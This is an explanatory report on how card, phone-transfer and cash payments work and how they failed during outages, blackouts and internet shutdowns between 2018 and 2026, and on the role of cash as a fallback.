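# Cash and offline payments as a safeguard when automated payment systems fail

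## How an everyday payment works and the ways it can fail

In a cash payment, coins or banknotes change hands. Electronic payments mostly work through messages between computers. The payer's bank approves the purchase, and the banks on each side then adjust their customers' balances. This works only while electricity, data networks and several companies' systems are all running, and only if no one with the power to block the payment does so. Cash needs none of this at the moment of payment, and some electronic methods can also approve a payment offline, meaning without a live connection to the payer's bank. Central banks and civil defence agencies therefore treat cash and offline payments as a safeguard for when the ordinary system fails.

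Visa, the American card network, processed 257.5 billion transactions in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), and shoppers now tap a card or device for 79 per cent of its in-person payments. In some countries cash has almost disappeared from shops. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, reports in its *Payments Report 2026* (2026) that 5 per cent of the people it surveyed in 2025 had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop, down from 40 per cent fifteen years earlier. The figure is 2 per cent in Norway and 8 per cent in Denmark. Cash is still the most common way to pay in shops in the euro area, though its use is falling there too. Sweden is a good example for following a payment closely, because it relies so heavily on electronic money and its central bank publishes how the parts of the system fit together.

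### Bearer money and account money

Bearer money, such as a banknote, belongs to whoever holds it and changes hands without anyone updating an account. Account money is a customer's claim on a bank or other institution, which keeps it as an entry in its books and must record every transfer. Salaries, card payments and transfers by phone all use account money.

According to *Central bank digital currencies* (2018), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that central banks own, cash and account money differ in what somebody has to check. A payee taking cash needs to verify the object to guard against counterfeiting, while an account system needs to verify the person to guard against identity theft. Digital bearer money carries the further risk of double-spending, which means paying two people with the same unit. A shopkeeper can inspect a note alone, but matching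 a person to an account takes a third party that holds the records. That third party may be unreachable, may keep a history of the customer's purchases, and may decline to help.

The form money takes does not determine who issued it. Banknotes are a liability of the central bank and ordinary bank balances are a liability of a commercial bank, but central banks also keep accounts, mainly for banks. A central bank digital currency (CBDC), which is digital money that the public could hold as a direct claim on the central bank, could work like banknotes or like account balances. *The technology of retail central bank digital currency*, a BIS publication, describes a choice for designers between tying access to an identity system and using cryptographic schemes that need no identification.

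### A card payment at the supermarket

Suppose a shopper in Stockholm buys groceries for 400 kronor with a debit card. The Riksbank describes the usual arrangement, the "four-party model", in its *Payments Report 2025* (2025). The parties are the shopper, the shop, the issuer (the shopper's bank, which issued the card) and the acquirer (the shop's payment provider, which collects the money). A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the acquirer to the issuer. Visa does not issue cards or lend money to cardholders.

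New Zealand's central bank, the RBNZ, divides an electronic payment into five steps: the card or other instrument meets the terminal, the payer gives an instruction, the bank authorises it, and then come clearing and settlement. The part that happens while the shopper waits goes roughly like this:

1. The till passes the amount to the card terminal, and the shopper taps the card, or inserts it and types a PIN. The shop needs electricity and a working till and terminal. A shopper who pays by phone also needs a charged battery.
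2. The terminal sends a request to the acquirer. This takes the shop's data connection, the telecoms company behind it, and the acquirer's own systems, which may run on computers rented from a cloud host.
3. The acquirer forwards the request to the card network, which routes it to the issuer. The network's data centres and its links to both companies must be up.
4. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the account holds enough money and that nothing points to fraud. Then it approves or declines. The bank's card system and its account records both have to respond.
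5. The answer returns along the same route, the terminal displays it, and the shopper leaves with the groceries.

This live check, in which the issuer approves or declines the payment, is called online authorisation. Visa says it responds in under a second. In a shop, the card and PIN usually prove the customer's identity, so no outside identity service is involved. Online purchases in the EU often require further proof, such as a code or, in Sweden, an electronic identity called BankID.

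The shop now has approval for the payment but has not yet received the money. The next step is clearing, in which the institutions exchange and reconcile the day's transactions and work out what each owes. They may also offset debts against each other, which is called netting. If customers of bank A have spent 10 million kronor at shops that bank B serves, and customers of bank B have spent 8 million at shops that bank A serves, a single transfer of 2 million from bank A to bank B covers both. Settlement is the transfer between institutions that pays off these debts. The issuer takes the 400 kronor from the shopper's account and pays the acquirer, and the acquirer pays the shop the purchase price minus a fee. Part of that fee, called interchange, generally goes to the issuer.

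A payment is final once nobody can reverse or invalidate it. The CPMI, the committee through which central banks set standards for payment systems, describes final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer that occurs at a legally defined moment (*A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*). For a card purchase, that moment comes well after the shopper has gone home. Even then, the shopper can usually dispute the charge through the card network, and if the dispute succeeds, the money is returned as a new payment.

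Risk also depends on where a payment settles. Swedish bank transfers settle in RIX, the Riksbank's own system, where the banks hold accounts. Visa and Mastercard payments in Sweden settle in foreign commercial banks, which could in principle go bankrupt while the money is in transit. Because cards carry more than 90 per cent of Swedish in-store payments, the Riksbank has opened talks with both networks about moving this settlement into RIX. Card payments in Britain already settle mainly in central bank money. In Australia, according to AusPayNet's *Card Payments*, banks that issue cards directly must hold their own settlement account at the central bank.

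### A transfer by phone, and a banknote

If the shopper pays with Swish, the Swedish service for sending money by phone, no card network is involved. The shopper approves the payment with BankID. The shopper's bank reduces the shopper's balance and transfers central bank money to the shop's bank in RIX, and the shop's bank increases the shop's balance. All of this takes seconds, including settlement, which for a card payment happens a day or more later.

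Because an instant transfer settles within seconds, more systems have to work at the same time. A card payment can go through at the till while the settlement system is down, because settlement can wait. An instant transfer between two banks needs a charged phone, a data connection, BankID, the Swish service, both banks and the settlement system to work within the same few seconds. Dependence on BankID is a particular weakness. It has more than 8.5 million users, and the Riksbank reported in early 2025 that no other electronic identity in Sweden could authorise payments.

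Early finality also changes who bears a loss, because a transfer that settles in seconds leaves a fraud victim little time to notice. Swedish police recorded a 12 per cent rise in 2024 in frauds where the criminal persuades the victim to approve something with an e-identification, for instance by posing as the victim's bank. Banks rarely compensate the victims.

A banknote payment takes a single step. The shopper hands over a 500-krona note, the cashier checks it and gives 100 kronor in change, and the payment is complete. No bank has to authorise it, no institutions have to clear or settle it, and the shop can keep or spend the note. The cashier needs enough light to examine the note, change in the drawer and a reason to trust that the note is genuine. The shop later needs a way to get its takings to a bank, which depends on separate companies, vans and depots, but these don't have to be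 reachable while the customer is paying.

### Accident, attack and refusal

A payment that depends on several components fails more often than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a payment needs eight components, each of which works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others. All eight would work at once about 99.2 per cent of the time (0.999⁸), so payments would fail for roughly 70 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single component. Visa advertises "six-9's" reliability for its network, equivalent to about half a minute of downtime a year, but a payment can still fail if the shop's terminal is down.

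Adding a second way to pay helps a great deal if it shares nothing with the first. Two separate eight-link chains would both be down at the same time for about half an hour a year. If they share two links, such as the shop's electricity and its data connection, the figure rises to nearly 18 hours. The true gap is probably wider, because real failures cluster and one power cut can take out many links together. The CPMI calls a part whose failure brings down the whole system a single point of failure. The RBA's *Payments System* reports that the Australian central bank's board considered the related risks of relying on outside suppliers, and on too few of them, in 2025 and 2026.

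Accidents are the most familiar cause of payment failures. In 2025 IT faults briefly interrupted the part of RIX that handles large payments, which was available 99.78 per cent of the time, short of the Riksbank's target of 99.85 per cent. Bankgirot, which clears Swedish bank transfers, also had a few disruptions, which started at its subcontractors. According to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*, when communications break down, the issuer cannot run its usual checks on a card. The sale then stops unless the card's chip can approve the payment itself and the amount is within the floor limit, the largest single card payment a shop may accept offline at the issuer's risk.

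Deliberate attacks can look the same to shoppers as accidental failures. In spring 2025 attackers repeatedly disrupted both BankID and Swish with distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until real users cannot get through. The companies have since improved their protection, and the Riksbank reports fewer attacks that autumn. Attackers may also want the system to keep running so that they can steal through it. In February 2016 thieves used compromised credentials against the central bank of Bangladesh, and the payment system accepted their instructions as real. The system failed to identify who was giving the instructions, a weakness that the BIS associates with account money.

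A payment can also fail when nothing has broken, because a bank, card network, government or other body with authority over the system refuses the payment or the customer. Declining a card because the account is empty is routine. The harder cases involve people who have the money and still cannot use it. Banks must carry out checks under sanctions and money-laundering rules, and as a result they sometimes close an account or refuse to open one. The Riksbank wants banks to consider milder measures first. Swedish banks have also agreed on anti-fraud measures that include shutting criminals out of Swish and BankID.

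A person who is refused a bank account in Sweden cannot get BankID, and without BankID cannot use Swish or enter many of the country's unstaffed shops. Engineers' usual measures do not capture these refusals. The CPMI's definition of operational risk covers faulty systems, human error, management failures and outside disruption, including accidents and attacks, but not the refusal of a customer. A payment system's reported availability could be perfect on a day when it turned thousands of people away.

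### Three tests

Anyone weighing a form of money as a safeguard therefore needs to ask more than whether it survives a power cut. Does it work when systems are down? Who can see the payment? And who can block it? Here is how the three payments at the supermarket compare:

| | Works when systems are down? | Who can see it? | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card with online authorisation | No | The shop, acquirer, card network and issuer | The shop, acquirer, card network or issuer, and any authority that can instruct them |
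| Instant transfer by phone | No | The payee, both banks and the transfer service | Either bank, the transfer service or the identity service, and any authority that can instruct them |
| Banknote | Yes, if the shopper has notes and the shop has change | The people present | The shop, by not taking cash |

A payment method can do well on one test and worse on another. A card whose chip approves a purchase offline does well on the first, but the terminal sends the transaction on once the connection returns, so the acquirer and the issuer still see it. The issuer also sets in advance how much the chip can approve. Cash does well on all three tests in the table, and its one weak entry is that shops can refuse it. About one in three people in Sweden who have wanted to pay cash in a shop have been refused.

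A payment method that does well on the second and third tests is also useful to criminals. Cash lets payers stay anonymous, which makes it useful for hiding the proceeds of crime, and Swedish police say that criminals commonly carry such cash out of the country to launder it or fund more crime. Some shops stopped accepting cash for this reason.

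## Outages at processors, software suppliers and telecoms networks

A shop can be unable to take card payments even when its own power, till and terminal are working. Between 2018 and 2026, faults at an acquirer, a telecoms carrier, a card network and an issuing bank each caused this. A fifth fault, in a settlement system, delayed wages and welfare payments but did not affect shoppers. In at least four of the five cases, a backup existed but did not take over in time.

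### Worldpay, June 2026

Worldpay, one of the world's largest payment processors, handles card payments for a large share of British shops and pubs. On the evening of 23 June 2026, a disturbance on the national grid briefly cut the power to one of its data centres. The backup supply "failed to properly engage", according to Worldpay's *Incident Report* (2026), and the building lost all power. Its network equipment shut down and restarted, but several devices did not recover until technicians worked on them by hand. Staff also had to reroute traffic manually to another data centre. Card authorisations failed intermittently from 8.31 to 11.05 p.m. British time. When Worldpay wrote the report, it did not yet know why the backup power had failed.

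*Worldpay outage leaves pubs and shops scrambling for cash during England match* (Ingham, 2026) describes card failures at pubs, restaurants and Tesco supermarkets on the night England played Ghana in the football World Cup. Several pubs put up cash-only notices, and videos showed queues at cash machines. Venues kept serving if they had a second terminal from a different acquirer, a cash float or a way to take cards offline, but card-only pubs with no backup could sell nothing.

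Worldpay did not say how many payments failed. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, logged more than 1,000 reports about Tesco, but complaints are a poor guide to lost sales. Trading on the day of England's previous match, against Croatia, gives a better hint of what was at stake. Rolfe's *Worldpay Outage Disrupts Card Payments During England Match* quotes card data from the payments company Clover showing that pubs and bars handled 91 per cent more transactions than usual that day.

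### Rogers and Interac, July 2022

The network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, failed at 4.58 a.m. Eastern time on 8 July 2022 and stayed down for 26 hours, cutting off more than 12 million customers. The best account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent inquiry for the Canadian telecoms regulator.

Rogers was in the sixth stage of a seven-stage upgrade to its core network, the central routers that carried all its mobile, home and business traffic. While tidying up configuration files, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached those routers. Routers use this information to decide where to send data, but they can hold only a limited amount. The core routers overloaded and crashed within minutes. Rogers had not set an overload limit, which could have prevented the crash.

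The company originally rated the upgrade as high risk. Because the earlier stages went well, its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the sixth stage's rating to low, which allowed staff to skip laboratory testing and the higher levels of approval. Xona Partners found that this went against industry norms for a change to such a filter.

Recovery was slow because the repair tools depended on the network that had failed. Engineers normally reached the routers remotely over a management network that ran through the same core, so Rogers had to send people to the equipment in person. Staff phones also ran on the Rogers network, so the company had to send out SIM cards from rival operators. It took about 14 hours to find the cause.

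The Rogers outage affected shops by stopping Interac's debit card network, the largest in Canada. It also stopped e-Transfer, Interac's popular service for sending money. Interac (2023) says it would normally handle nearly 25 million transactions on a day like that one. Interac had bought redundant networks with separate circuits, but they all depended on Rogers. By June 2023 it had added a second carrier and a third link with enough capacity to carry its traffic.

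Credit cards run on other networks, and many of them kept working. iPhone in Canada's *Can't Send Interac e-Transfers?* (2022), published the same day, reported that most businesses were taking only cash and credit cards. Cash was harder to get. Interac carries most of the country's cash machine transactions and debit purchases, according to Vixio's *Canadian Telco Outage Causes Payments System Havoc*, and several banks said their machines were down. CashEssentials, a site that promotes cash, reported in *Canada Internet Outage Brings Down Debit Payments* that the Royal Bank of Canada's machines went offline while shops were going cash-only. Cash therefore helped people who already had some, and others had to find a working machine. According to Interac's incident times, which Central 1's *Alert!* passed on to financial institutions, e-Transfer returned at 5.24 a.m. on 9 July, more than 24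 hours after it stopped.

### Visa Europe, June 2018

Between 2.35 p.m. on Friday 1 June 2018 and 12.45 a.m. the next day, 5.2 million of the 51.2 million payments sent to Visa's European systems failed. About 2.4 million of the failures were in Britain, affecting 1.7 million cards. Finextra reported these figures in *Visa says 5.2m payments failed during 10 hour outage*, citing a letter from Charlotte Hogg, Visa's European chief executive, to the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

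Visa ran two data centres, each able to process every European payment alone. Each site also had two core switches, the devices that direct traffic between computers, with one able to replace the other. Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals rare datacentre switch fault as root cause* quotes the letter as saying that a component in a switch at the main site suffered a "very rare partial failure", which stopped the backup switch from activating. Standby equipment usually activates only when it detects a clear sign that the main unit has failed, and a unit that has only partly failed may not produce one.

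The second data centre should then have carried the load, because the two sites synchronised their messages so that either could replace the other. But the faulty site kept trying to synchronise with the healthy one, and the resulting backlog slowed the healthy site's processing of new payments, as Banking Day's *Foreign News* explains. Visa also admitted that it had no software to detect this kind of failure automatically, according to Tech Monitor.

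Because the failure was partial, about half of the payments that failed went through on a second attempt, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Visa's UK Network Outage*. In roughly 2.6 million other cases, the customer had to pay another way or go without. The fault was in Visa's own processing, so customers who also had a Mastercard could have used it in shops that accepted it.

An independent review followed, and Visa accepted all its recommendations. In March 2019 the Bank of England (2019), which supervises Visa Europe, announced supervisory action over the incident.

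### Barclays, January 2025

The Barclays failure lasted from 31 January to 2 February 2025, beginning on a payday for many people and the deadline for British tax returns. According to Financial Institutions News' *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025), the bank told MPs that 56 per cent of online payments had failed, and it expected to pay customers between £5 million and £7.5 million in compensation.

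A failure at an issuer affects only that bank's customers, but it can do so in any shop, whichever terminal or acquirer the shop uses. A decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, shows how uneven the effects of a Barclays outage were. Barclays accepted that one customer, Mr A, had a card payment for a warranty declined because of the outage, and that his online balance might have been wrong. The ombudsman was not persuaded that he had been without access to money all weekend, and his direct debits appeared to have gone out on the Monday. However, the ombudsman found that the £25 Barclays had paid him was too little.

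### The euro area's settlement system, February 2025

Banks in the euro area pay one another through T2, which the European Central Bank (ECB) runs with the central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. A related system, T2S, settles trades in securities. On 27 February 2025 both went down, T2 for around 10 hours and T2S for around 8.

A component in the storage system caused the outage. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* states that the component and its redundancy mechanism failed simultaneously, which the vendor called unprecedented. The ECB had a second site available but delayed switching to it because staff first suspected a database fault. That suspicion made caution reasonable, because a second site protects against broken hardware but not against errors in the records, which would be copied there too.

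Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reconstructs the day from interviews and the ECB's messages to banks. Trouble started shortly after 8 a.m. in Frankfurt. Central bank staff first searched the transactions for a nonexistent error, and the ECB identified the faulty hardware only in the afternoon. The move to the backup began shortly before 4 p.m. and finished at 5.15 p.m., so it took little more than an hour, while the diagnosis took most of the working day. The Rogers engineers also spent more than half of their 26 hours finding the cause.

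Meanwhile, banks could use an emergency channel for critical payments, but staff had to enter each one by hand. Only a few dozen went through, in a system that handles hundreds of thousands of payments a day. The other payments waited in a queue.

The ECB outage had almost no effect on shop payments. Reuters' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system* (2025) reported that evening that regular bank customers had not felt the interruption. Card purchases could be settled later, and TIPS, the ECB's system for settling instant transfers, was partially disrupted for only about an hour.

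The failure delayed welfare payments to more than 15,000 mostly elderly and poor Greeks, as well as many salaries and pensions in Austria. If it had lasted into Friday, the month's main payday, it could have affected millions. Alistair Milne, an economist at Loughborough Business School, told Reuters that banks would then have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not yet come in. A spare card does not help someone whose pension has not been paid, and cash helps only if that person already has some saved.

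### What people used instead

| Failed component | Outage | Length | Known scale | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer's data centre | Worldpay, 23 June 2026 | 2 h 34 min | No count of payments | Terminals from another acquirer; cash |
| Telecoms carrier's core routers | Rogers, 8–9 July 2022 | 26 h | Over 12 million Rogers customers; Interac normally handles nearly 25 million payments on such a day | Credit cards; cash already in hand |
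| Card network's switch | Visa Europe, 1–2 June 2018 | 10 h 10 min | 5.2 million of 51.2 million payments failed | A second attempt; other card networks; cash |
| Issuing bank's systems | Barclays, 31 January–2 February 2025 | Three days, in part | 56 per cent of online payments failed | An account at another bank; cash already in hand |
| Settlement system's storage | T2, 27 February 2025 | About 10 h | Over 15,000 Greek welfare recipients, and many Austrian employees and pensioners, received money late | Ordinary payments in shops; an emergency channel for a few dozen urgent bank payments |

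Reporters saw the fallbacks being used during the Worldpay and Rogers outages. For Visa and Barclays, the last column is inferred from where the fault was. Mastercard payments do not pass through Visa's switches, and other banks do not use Barclays' computers.

The most useful substitute was usually one that didn't depend on the failed system, and cash was the only one that depended on none of these systems at the moment of sale. A second card helps when a card network or issuer fails, but not when the shop's only acquirer is down. A second acquirer solves that problem, but doesn't help a customer whose bank has failed. There is little evidence about cards that approve payments offline. Ingham lists an offline option among the things that kept some venues selling during the Worldpay outage, but doesn't give the number of venues or payments.

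Nobody measured the use of cash in any of these outages. Visa counted the card payments that failed and those that succeeded on a second try, but its records do not show whether a shopper whose card failed then paid in cash or left without buying. The only evidence for cash is notices in pubs, videos of queues and same-day news reports. These show that cash kept some trade going, but not whether it replaced a tenth of the lost card sales or most of them. Hourly withdrawals from cash machines would give a rough estimate for an outage like Worldpay's, in which the machines worked.

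### How often payments stop

In early 2025 the Treasury Committee asked nine large UK banks and building societies to list their failures. They had at least 803 hours of outages, or 33 days, in about two years, according to the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages*. The Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days' worth of IT glitches* (2025) reports at least 158 incidents between January 2023 and February 2025. The average incident therefore lasted about five hours, and each institution averaged a little over 40 hours of outages a year. A component that works 99.9 per cent of the time would be down for about 9 hours a year.

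The comparison is rough. Some of those hours may have involved a mobile app or one type of transfer while the bank's cards kept working, but the total also leaves out some of the worst days, namely the three-day Barclays failure and the problems at several banks on 28 February 2025. Compensation is no better as a measure of harm, because it varies so much between banks. The Global Treasurer's *Banks face growing scrutiny over IT failures as compensation costs mount* (2025) puts Barclays' potential bill for the two years at £12.5 million, and the next highest, Bank of Ireland's, at £350,000.

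Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, payment companies and other financial firms must report serious computer failures. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the three EU agencies that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025. More than 60 per cent were at banks and 16 per cent at payment firms. Half involved a malfunction of the firm's systems, and cyberattacks accounted for 10 per cent.

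Most of these incidents were small, with 58 per cent affecting fewer than 1,000 transactions or none. Thirty incidents, about 1 per cent, affected more than a million transactions each, but they may stem from fewer than thirty separate events because every firm that an event hits files its own report. The count also omits about 15 per cent of the year's notified incidents, for which firms had not sent a final report by the cut-off date, and it gives no total of hours. The British figures are therefore still the better guide to how long customers go without service, and the European figures are the better guide to how many firms are hit.

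A payment system can meet its annual availability target despite a long outage. T2 was available 99.8 per cent of the time in 2025, above its target of 99.7 per cent, even though it was down for about 10 hours. The ECB measures availability over a business day of a little more than 16 hours, or roughly 4,100 hours a year. The target therefore allows about 12 hours of downtime, all of which could fall on the day before payday. T2 had 43 incidents of all sizes that year. It failed again on 29 June 2026, and then for about 40 minutes in early July. Euronext reported that the ECB blamed a software update for both failures.

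### One supplier behind many banks

The European Supervisory Authorities trace 29 per cent of the 2025 incidents to failures at third parties, such as technology suppliers, other financial firms or infrastructure operators. In Britain, the two most common causes the nine banks gave were problems at outside suppliers and planned system changes, according to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. These causes overlap when a supplier makes the change. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, including some that ran shop tills.

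Shared suppliers also explain why failures come in clusters. Many small banks in the EU belong to groups that use common infrastructure, and the same large companies supply their account systems, payment processing and network connections. The authorities describe a "multiplier effect", in which a single failure can lead to dozens of major incidents. About 8 per cent of the year's incidents affected more than ten countries. This weakens the usual advice to keep an account at a second bank. The second account helps if the two banks' systems are separate, but customers cannot easily find out whether they are.

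Regulators have started to supervise the suppliers directly. In July 2026 Britain extended its financial oversight to the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle under a law passed in 2023, International Business Times UK's *Banking Outages Put Big Tech in the Spotlight* (2026) reported. These companies run much of the banks' technology, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026). The EU authorities have drawn up their own list of critical technology suppliers, but warn that banks' dependence on companies outside the list also needs attention. They base the list on a register of financial firms' technology contracts, which they plan to compare with the incident reports to see where many firms rely on the same supplier. Such a register could reveal a shared dependence before an outage occurs, whereas Interac learned how much its separate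 circuits relied on Rogers only when Rogers failed.

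## Payments during blackouts, disasters and war

When Visa's European network failed, shoppers could still pay with a Mastercard. But a regional power cut or mobile internet shutdown can stop all electronic payments at once, because they rely on the same power or data connections. People then depend on the cash they already hold, the shops that can still sell, and the few cash machines that have their own power and a data connection. How well that works depends largely on how long the disruption lasts.

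### The Iberian blackout, hour by hour

At 12.33 p.m. on Monday 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of Europe's and collapsed. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), an ECB study of cash in crises. Half the peninsula had power again by late evening, but some areas waited about 22 hours. Phone and data connections failed too, and in many places they returned two hours after the electricity did.

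In *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*, Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025) of the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, tracked the day's payments minute by minute. They compared them with payments on Monday 7 April because the two mornings were at very similar levels until the power failed.

At the worst moments, small shops made over 80 per cent fewer card sales than normal. Sales fell because computers, invoicing tools and weighing scales had no power, and many restaurants and other small businesses closed. Flat batteries in the card terminals were probably not the main reason, since a terminal lasts about 24 hours in average use.

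Large retailers, by contrast, made almost as many card sales as usual in the early afternoon. They were more likely to have generators, and some could approve card payments offline. Some also gained customers from shops that had closed. Their sales dropped further below normal in the late afternoon, which Cremades and colleagues attribute mostly to weaker demand or to shops having less to sell, rather than to payment faults.

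Card payments between noon and midnight came to €340 million, 55 per cent less than the €757 million of 7 April. The fall varied a lot by type of business:

| Type of business | 7 April (€ million) | 28 April (€ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large distribution firms and food | 225 | 147 | −35% |
| Hotels | 32 | 19 | −41% |
| Petrol stations | 43 | 23 | −46% |
| Restaurants | 69 | 26 | −62% |
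| Supermarkets | 46 | 17 | −63% |
| Other retail trade | 148 | 45 | −69% |
| Rail travel | 0.8 | 0.2 | −73% |

The large distribution firms took 43 per cent of all card spending that afternoon and evening, up from 30 per cent on a normal Monday. The smaller "supermarkets" category lost nearly two-thirds of its card sales, even though people still needed food. Whether a shop could stay open therefore seems to have mattered more than what it sold.

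Online sales also fell sharply during the blackout, partly because retailers' own servers had lost power. Traffic on Bizum, the Spanish service for sending money by phone, dropped by more than 75 per cent. The large banks' apps were still running on backup power at headquarters, but customers could not connect to them. The systems that clear and settle payments between banks mostly worked normally, except that the main and alternative communication channels for instant transfers both had problems late in the afternoon.

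BBVA Research's *El apagón en tiempo real* (2025), which uses data from customers of the Spanish bank BBVA, found a smaller fall in card spending, of about 41 per cent in the blacked-out areas. It compared the day with Mondays in April 2024, and its figure probably includes the morning before the power failed. Card spending also fell by about 7 per cent in the places that kept their electricity, which were the Balearic and Canary Islands and the North African cities of Ceuta and Melilla. BBVA Research suggests this was because mobile coverage was patchy and some online shops' payment pages ran on the mainland.

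### Who had cash, and who had to find it

Cash machines were little help to people who had no cash. They need electricity and a data connection, and fewer than 4 per cent of Spain's machines had an alternative power source. Most of the others have a battery that lasts 10 to 20 minutes, enough to shut down safely. According to González Constán's *How do we pay when the power goes out?* (2026), some of the machines that kept working ran out of banknotes, while others went out of service with notes still inside. Withdrawals fell by 34 per cent over the day, according to Banco de España figures.

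People who already had cash were much better off, because they could pay at any shop that was open. In an ECB survey in 2024, 39 per cent of Spaniards said they kept cash at home as a precaution. Many more probably had some in a wallet, since cash is still the most common way to pay in Spanish shops and 57 per cent of people used it every day in 2025. In Sweden, where shoppers rarely use cash, far fewer people would probably be carrying any during a similar blackout.

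As in the outages at payment companies, nobody counted the cash purchases. CaixaBank Research (2025) warns that its estimate of lost restaurant spending is a maximum, because its data cover card payments but not cash. The same caution applies to all the card figures above. Some of the missing €417 million was paid in cash, some was spent later in the week, and some was never spent.

The recovery gives a rough idea of how many payments had been postponed. Compared with similar days the week before, card purchases were 9 per cent higher on 29 April and 33 per cent higher on 30 April, which made up for only part of their fall. Bizum payments were 78 and then 132 per cent higher, which more than made up for their fall. Cash withdrawals rose the most relative to their earlier fall, to 114 and then 105 per cent above normal. Banks and cash transport companies hurried to refill the cash machines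 and collected 15 per cent more cash from the Banco de España than on the same two days of 2024.

Some of those withdrawals replaced notes that people had spent on the Monday, and some built up a reserve in case the power failed again. Faella and Zamora-Pérez tried to work out whether restocking alone could explain the rise. They estimate that withdrawals on the mainland in the following days were about 41 per cent higher than they would have been if people had returned to normal after a day of being unable to withdraw. People on the islands also seem to have withdrawn cash as a precaution. BBVA's customers there withdrew 67 per cent more than usual on the day of the blackout, even though the islands still had power and cards were working. Some of them may have been about to travel to the mainland.

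### Four crises in the ECB study

The blackout is one of four crises that Faella and Zamora-Pérez compare. For the other three they use net issuance, the value of banknotes that central banks issue minus the value returned to them. They fit a statistical model to demand for notes before each crisis and, where possible, to its relationship with demand in unaffected countries. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figures and the model's projection of what would have happened without the crisis.

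| Crisis | Basis for the projection | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Greek debt crisis, seven months from December 2014 | The Netherlands, Austria and Finland | About €72 million a day of extra notes, reaching €11.2 billion after six months |
| Covid-19, 90 days from 24 January 2020 | The same days in earlier years | About €19.5 billion of extra notes across the euro area |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, one month from 24 February 2022 | Spain, France, Italy and Portugal | 36 per cent more net issuance in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Finland, or over €211 million in total |
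| Iberian blackout, the days after 28 April 2025 | Earlier withdrawals, adjusted for weekdays and holidays | Withdrawals about 41 per cent higher on the Spanish mainland |

The Covid estimate is the weakest because the pandemic reached every euro country, leaving none for comparison. The other estimates rest on better comparisons. After the invasion of Ukraine, demand for notes jumped more in countries whose capitals were closer to Kyiv, including countries where people rarely use cash in shops. This pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the invasion, though refugees arriving from Ukraine may account for a little of it.

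These figures show much more about how many notes people want in a crisis than about how they pay. During the pandemic, people held more cash but used it less in shops. Electronic payments in Finland and Estonia kept working after the invasion, and the extra demand for cash levelled off in about three weeks, which fits households building up a reserve once. The blackout was the only case in which a large share of electronic payments stopped, and cash withdrawals fell that day because people couldn't get to the money.

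In Greece in 2015, government restrictions, rather than broken cash machines, limited people's access to their money. Net issuance of cash passed €300 million on 18 June alone, after talks between euro area finance ministers failed to release more funds. At the end of that month the government closed the banks and limited how much each person could withdraw per day. People who had withdrawn their money beforehand already had it in hand, while others could get theirs only in limited daily amounts.

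### Russia's mobile internet shutdowns

Since May 2025, Russian authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet, saying this helps defend against Ukrainian drones. The Moscow Times (2025), citing the monitoring project Na Svyazi, reported at least 2,830 disruptions by 11 August, more than 2,000 of them in July. Krasnoyarsk region lost mobile internet for five straight days. By late November the project was recording shutdowns every day in more than 50 regions, and Ulyanovsk region had cut off mobile internet until the end of the war, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

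Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) describes how the shutdowns reached the centres of Moscow and St Petersburg in March 2026. Unlike in Spain, the electricity stayed on in Moscow, so shops could open and tills worked. But many card terminals and cash machines connect through the mobile network, and residents told The Moscow Times (2026) that at times they could not pay by card, withdraw cash or pick up online orders. Anyone who hadn't withdrawn cash before a shutdown could therefore be unable to pay, a risk the newspaper Kommersant pointed out when Moscow's mobile internet failed again in early May.

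The Russian authorities keep a "white list" of services that should stay reachable when the rest of the mobile internet is off. In June 2026 only ten of about 300 banks had approval to join it, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Почему в "белые списки" нужно включить все российские банки?* (2026), which cites an interview with Denis Lipaev, the head of the Association of Banks of Russia. He argued that the list should include every bank. One resident of central Moscow said that even the listed services had stopped working in her district. In May the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said that the government and telecoms companies had found ways to connect cash machines and terminals without mobile internet, and that banks were testing them, according to Interfax's *Russian Digital Development Ministry, telecoms develop mechanism to operate ATMs, payment terminals* (2026).

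Cash in circulation in Russia rose by about 600 billion roubles in April 2026, the largest monthly increase since the mobilisation of September 2022 apart from the usual December peaks, according to *Russians turn to cash as Internet blackouts disrupt payments* (Bloomberg, in The Star, 2026). Interfax's *Прирост наличных денег в обращении в ноябре упал в пять раз* (2026) puts the increase from February to November at 3.6 trillion roubles, compared with 1 trillion in the whole of 2025. The monthly increase peaked at 643 billion roubles in July and had fallen to 43 billion by November.

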